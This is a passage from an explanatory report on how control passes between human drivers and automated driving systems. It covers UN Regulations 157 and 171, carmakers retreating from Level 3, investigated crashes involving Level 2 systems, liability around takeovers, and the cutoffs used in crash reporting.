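The argument for letting the car refuse a takeover is that people also make dangerous mistakes. Someone who wakes suddenly may jerk the wheel, and someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car speeds up. Designers of a Level 4 vehicle may therefore block sudden takeovers. Drivers also make many deliberate interventions for reasons other than safety, like the commuters who overruled their cars to speed.

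In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the program could reject a person's action during an intervention and use the rule-based driver's instead. It accepted 60–70% of actions from people with at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator. For people with less than an hour of practice, the share fell almost to zero by late in training, which the researchers attribute to fatigue or inconsistency. Removing the rule-based alternative raised the total collision cost during training from 17 to 39, so letting the software refuse some human actions seems to have prevented collisions, even though the rule-based driver performed poorly on its own.

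Their program accepts the person's action only if

$$V_H - V_R \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $V_H$ and $V_R$ are the estimated values of the person's action and the rule-based one. The dispute over final authority is largely about what $\varepsilon$ should be. A positive value means the person has to be better by some margin, and a very negative one means the person nearly always wins.

Suppose a driver swerves onto the verge to avoid a child whom the sensors haven't detected. The software values the swerve at −50 and carrying straight on at −1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0, it blocks the swerve and the car hits the child. With $\varepsilon$ at −60, it allows the swerve, but it also lets a sleepy driver drift onto the same verge. No single value of $\varepsilon$ is right for both cases, so the software needs evidence about the driver as well as the road.

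It is much easier to justify software that refuses to accelerate towards a detected obstacle than software that refuses to brake. Wrongly blocking the accelerator when a wall is a metre ahead leaves the car stuck until the driver finds another way to move it, whereas wrongly blocking the brake may kill someone. Even so, drivers need to be able to override a blocked accelerator, for example to get off a railway crossing.

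## How cars on sale decide, and what their crashes show

Cars on sale use fixed rules to choose the driver, rather than managers that learned from simulated crashes. Engineers decide in advance which events end automated driving, and the software checks for them. For Level 3 cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping sets many of those events and the time limits that apply after them. The manufacturer must also declare every type of situation in which the car will request a takeover, so that a testing body can check the list. Such a list would be hard to write for a neural network that chooses a driver ten times a second.

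Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The amended version of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, and the details below follow the amended version.

### What makes a Level 3 car request a takeover

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the exit if nobody responds. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop, and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the request must therefore come at least about 525 metres before the exit. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as fog or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

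The car also has to monitor the person. It requests a takeover if they unbuckle their seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It counts them as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if they ignore the warning for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

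Someone who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before getting a takeover request, and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds. The automated driver still monitors the road during this time and has to deal with whatever happens on it, which reduces the danger.

None of these triggers is based on comparing the two drivers. A Level 3 car must ask a sleeping person to take over even when the automated driver is working well, whereas a manager following the break-even rule would never give that person control. The request makes sense as a test of whether the person is available as the fallback. If they respond, the car can rely on them later, and if they don't, it stops.

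The lack of a comparison between the person and the software matters more in fog. The car can check that the person is looking at the road, but not whether they will drive better than the software would if it slowed down.

### The ten seconds after the request

A takeover request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If the person is reading the news on the car's display, the car must switch the news off at once. The automated system keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless something on the road requires it or a braking jolt, used as a warning at low speed, stops the car. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or something else the person can feel.

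If the person still hasn't taken over, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation sets no general deadline for starting it. After a severe failure of the car or the automated driver, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

If takeover times average 3 seconds and vary as much as estimated earlier, only about 0.3% of people would need more than ten seconds to take over. But a sleeping person may not respond at all.

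The person can take over by steering, or by holding the wheel and pressing a pedal. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the person is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. Someone who wakes up and brakes hard without touching the wheel will slow the car, but the automated system will keep steering.

Regulation 157 generally lets the driver override the car, with two exceptions. The software may weaken or block an input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The rules therefore already let a car limit or delay a takeover in the few seconds when a sudden one would be most dangerous, but this protection depends on the software detecting the danger correctly.

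Once the person has taken over, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, someone could take over and then let go of the wheel, believing the car was still driving. A steering aid may fade out gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on.

If nobody takes over, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes. A stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, which gives them a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. After the stop, the automated system switches off, and someone must restart the car before reactivating it.

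### When the person never stops being the driver

Level 2 cars come under a different regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems. These can steer, brake and accelerate for long periods, but the driver remains responsible for driving, so the system has no responsibility to hand back.

| | Level 3, Regulation 157 | Level 2, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
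| Limits the car must recognise | Every situation in which it needs to hand over | Those it is able to detect; the maker must document and justify the rest |
| Notice before the software gives up | At least 10 seconds to respond, except after a severe failure | "Appropriate" notice of a limit that it detects in advance |
| Person looks away | Allowed, if they remain available | Warning within 5 seconds |
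| No response to warnings | Car stops | Car stops |

*Requirements of Regulation 157 as amended in January 2023, and of the original version of Regulation 171.*

The first row explains many of the crashes described below. The rules require a Level 3 car to request a takeover before it drives into a situation it can't handle. A Level 2 car doesn't have to, because the person is supposed to notice the problem without being told.

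To keep the person watching, the car monitors their eyes and hands at speeds above 10 km/h. If the person looks away for 5 seconds, the car must prompt them to look back. It must strengthen the prompt within another 3 seconds and, within 5 seconds of that, tell them to take control. If they still don't respond, the car must begin to stop no later than 18 seconds after they looked away. At 130 km/h, it travels about 180 metres before it has to give the first prompt and 650 metres before it has to begin stopping.

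A driver who keeps watching the road but takes their hands off the wheel gets the first prompt within 10 seconds. The car can't detect whether a driver facing forward is thinking about the road. UNECE acknowledges this limit in the regulation's introduction, along with the risk that people will supervise a system less as it gets better.

The rules for Level 2 have been loosening. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that opposes the change. The amendments would allow this with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on it elsewhere, including in towns.

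Norway's representative welcomed the package's stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records this reservation and the working party's decision to send the proposal to a vote in June. The concern is reasonable because a car that overtakes by itself while the person's hands are in their lap gives them even less to do in an already monotonous job.

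### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz went back to Level 2

After its annual conference in March 2026, BMW confirmed that it no longer offers Level 3. It had found too few buyers to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), and said it would return to higher levels once it had a business model that worked. In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) again reported that demand was weak and development was continuing.

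The system's price and limits help explain why few people bought it. It cost €5,110 in Germany and worked only up to 60 km/h. It did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C. The driver had to take over when the system reached any of these limits, so breaks from driving were short. A driver who started reading in a traffic jam would have to resume driving when the traffic sped up or it began to rain.

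BMW's Level 2 replacement for its Level 3 system costs €1,450 on the iX3. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching, according to TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*. The car can change lanes after the driver confirms with a glance. It also stops at red lights, and won't set off on green if its camera detects that the driver isn't paying attention. BMW plans to extend its Level 2 assistance on city and country roads in Germany from 2027, according to *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026).

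Mercedes-Benz has made a similar change, though the evidence for its reasons is less direct. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, which cites the trade paper Automotive News, reports that the new S-Class will not have Level 3 and that Mercedes expects the next generation of the system in a few years. The earlier system worked at up to 95 km/h. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that the company has paused Level 3 in new US cars because the technology proved too limited in real conditions.

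Both the cost and the handoff count against Level 3. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the cost of developing a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of Level 2. A carmaker also has to guarantee several seconds of safe driving after the car finds something it can't handle. FleetPoint suggests that Level 2 avoids this problem by keeping the driver engaged. Level 2 does free the carmaker from that legal duty, but the driver still has to take over when the software fails, possibly with no notice.

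Regulators have moved towards higher automation. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules that require an automated driver to perform at least as well as a competent human, UN News reports. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor their cars after sale and store data about what the automated driver did. The rules don't cover Level 2. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning, not a final validation of the technology.

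The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the first, which include Japan and Britain, accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which has no such arrangement. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted them told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News, and his date is probably more reliable.

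### Crashes with little or no warning

The cars in the crashes below all had Level 2 systems. In each crash, the software was, or may have been, steering and controlling the speed, while the law still counted the person as the driver. In several cases, nobody outside the company has published enough data to show what happened in the last few seconds.

**Xiaomi SU7, China, March 2025.** Three people died when an SU7 hit a concrete barrier at night on a motorway in Anhui province, where roadworks had closed the lane. According to a timeline Xiaomi published from the car's data a few days later, the assistance system was driving at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. About a second later, the driver took over, steered and braked. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was 97 km/h.

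Whether the driver could have stopped depends on when in that range the impact came. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² one second after the warning needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. The car would have travelled only about 60 metres in the two seconds after the warning, and nearly 120 metres in four. The person was formally in control at impact, but had been driving for three seconds at most. Regulation 157 would require a Level 3 car to be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane at any speed it was allowed to use.

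These figures come from Xiaomi, not from an independent investigation. The company said it had given the data to the police and would cooperate with them.

**Tesla Autopilot, 2018 to 2022.** NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It reported in June 2022 that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, on average. A car at 110 km/h travels at most about 30 metres in that time, so no driver could take over in time to avoid the crash. But in the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact.

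NHTSA's finding shows that we can't reliably tell who had been driving from who had control at impact. Some critics alleged that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver. The finding doesn't establish this, because a system may also switch off when it loses track of the road, or when the driver brakes or steers at the last moment.

By April 2024, NHTSA had analysed many more crashes. In 59 of the 109 with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak for what Autopilot allowed people to do. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it had recalled more than 2 million cars for a software update that added warnings. NHTSA then opened a separate investigation into whether the update had worked.

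**Ford BlueCruise** lets people drive hands-free on selected motorways while a camera monitors their eyes. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA confirmed that BlueCruise was in use immediately before both crashes. When it expanded its investigation in January 2025, it also described a likely weakness. At 62 mph (100 km/h) and above, the system was designed not to respond to stationary objects when it first detected them, to avoid braking for things that weren't there.

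This is a severe case of the trade-off between missed dangers and needless braking, and a designer can justify it only by relying on the driver. At 70 mph, a stationary car that becomes visible 150 metres ahead is less than five seconds away, and the software may not give the warning that would prompt a distracted person to look up. Police charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with offences including drink-driving, so that case also involves alleged intoxication, which an eye-tracking camera isn't designed to measure. Ford said that it was cooperating with NHTSA.

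**Tesla Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, 2026.** Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of the system in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the stage at which the agency can decide to seek a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and, citing Reuters, that it followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

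NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something else in the air is limiting what its cameras can see, and whether it warns the driver properly. This is similar to the fog problem at the start of the report. If the software doesn't detect the problem, it won't warn the driver about it, and the driver's lead time depends on how early they notice it themselves. The investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

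Just before midnight one night in September 2026, a Tesla Model X travelling at 39 mph left the road in Naples, Florida, hit a traffic light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. Tesla marked the assistance system as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*, which relays reporting by the news site Electrek. That status can mean either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information, so the public can't tell whether the car gave a warning. Police have not determined the cause.

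Late on October 13, 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through cones and flares into a closed section of a motorway and hit a parked patrol car. The crash seriously injured the two officers inside, who were there because of an earlier fatal crash. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* states as fact that the driver was using self-driving mode, but the only evidence made public is the driver's statement. The California Highway Patrol's post, which NDTV reproduces, attributes the claim to the driver and mentions only "driver-assistance technology". UA.News' *Tesla crashes into police car in California, two officers injured* explains that the car's logs should show whether the system was on. The logs may also show whether it gave a warning and how many seconds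 before the impact.

If the driver's account is true, the software missed a marked closure and the driver monitoring let the car keep going with the driver asleep. Regulation 171 requires a car to begin stopping within 18 seconds of detecting that the driver has looked away, but it doesn't apply to cars in the United States, and its time limits help only if the camera detects sleep. If the account is false, the crash is evidence about a tired driver and not about a handoff. The Highway Patrol said that assistance technology does not relieve drivers of responsibility in either case.

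### Who is liable before, during and after a handoff

At Level 2, a handoff doesn't change the driver's legal position. A person who takes over one second before a crash was already responsible for the car ten seconds earlier.

The manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The driver had Autopilot on and was pressing the accelerator while he reached for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed, and said it would appeal. Since the software was steering while the driver's foot set the speed, a legal test based only on who was in control gives no clear answer.

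At Level 3, who is responsible depends on whether the system is active and on the country. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), the system performs the driving task instead of the person while it is active on a motorway. Regulation 157 sets technical requirements but leaves drivers' duties to national law, so Interia's conclusion that the manufacturer is responsible for crashes during that time is too simple. In Germany, an injured person can claim from the car's keeper, and therefore from the keeper's insurer, whether the person or the system was driving. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

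German law allows a person to look away from traffic while a Level 3 system drives, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer drive as intended. A person who keeps reading after a request is therefore at fault, as is one who ignores a clear sign such as a burst tyre. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government has been bringing into force in stages, protects the person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

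**During the request,** the automated driver must keep driving safely. In Britain, the person's protection lasts until the end of the transition period, the time the car allows them to take over. They then lose it even if they haven't responded or touched the controls. The manufacturer can still be at fault if, for example, the car didn't give a warning it should have given.

**After the takeover,** the person is the driver again, with a driver's ordinary duties. This stage is the hardest to judge fairly. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds and hits a car in the next lane may have been careless, or may have done what most people would have done with so little time. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that can show how the person and the system interacted, so investigators should be able to establish when control changed. But the recorder can't show what the person had understood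 by then, so a court has to work that out from the lead time, the warnings and the state of the road. A designer has to make a similar judgment when deciding how to divide a collision penalty between two drivers.

### How crash reports treat a system that has just switched off

Under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, US carmakers must report qualifying crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For Level 2, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. The average Autopilot shutdown comes less than a second before impact, well inside that window, so a last-moment shutdown does not keep a crash out of the federal data.

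Other crash counts use different cutoffs. Tesla's own safety reports attribute a crash to Autopilot if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. Regulation 171 defines a safety-critical event as a serious crash that happens while the system is in "on" mode. This mode includes a stand-by state in which the software has stopped steering, so the definition covers a system that reaches a limit and goes into stand-by, but not one that the driver switches off completely a second before impact.

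| System stops driving | Counted if in use at impact | Five-second limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds before impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 seconds before impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 seconds before impact | No | No | Yes |
| 40 seconds before impact | No | No | No |

The 12-second case matters because a person who has been reading or sleeping may still be working out what is happening on the road. Under a five-second limit, their crash counts as ordinary human driving. The 30-second limit includes it, but also includes crashes by people who switched the system off at a motorway exit, drove normally for 25 seconds and then made an unrelated mistake. For a safety investigation, the wider limit is the better starting point, because investigators can remove irrelevant crashes later but can't examine unreported ones.

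A report under the order shows that the system was in use shortly before a crash. It doesn't assign blame, and it may give the public little other information, as the Naples report shows. To judge the handoff, investigators would need to know when the software detected the danger, when it gave a warning and when the person first responded. The carmaker usually holds that data.
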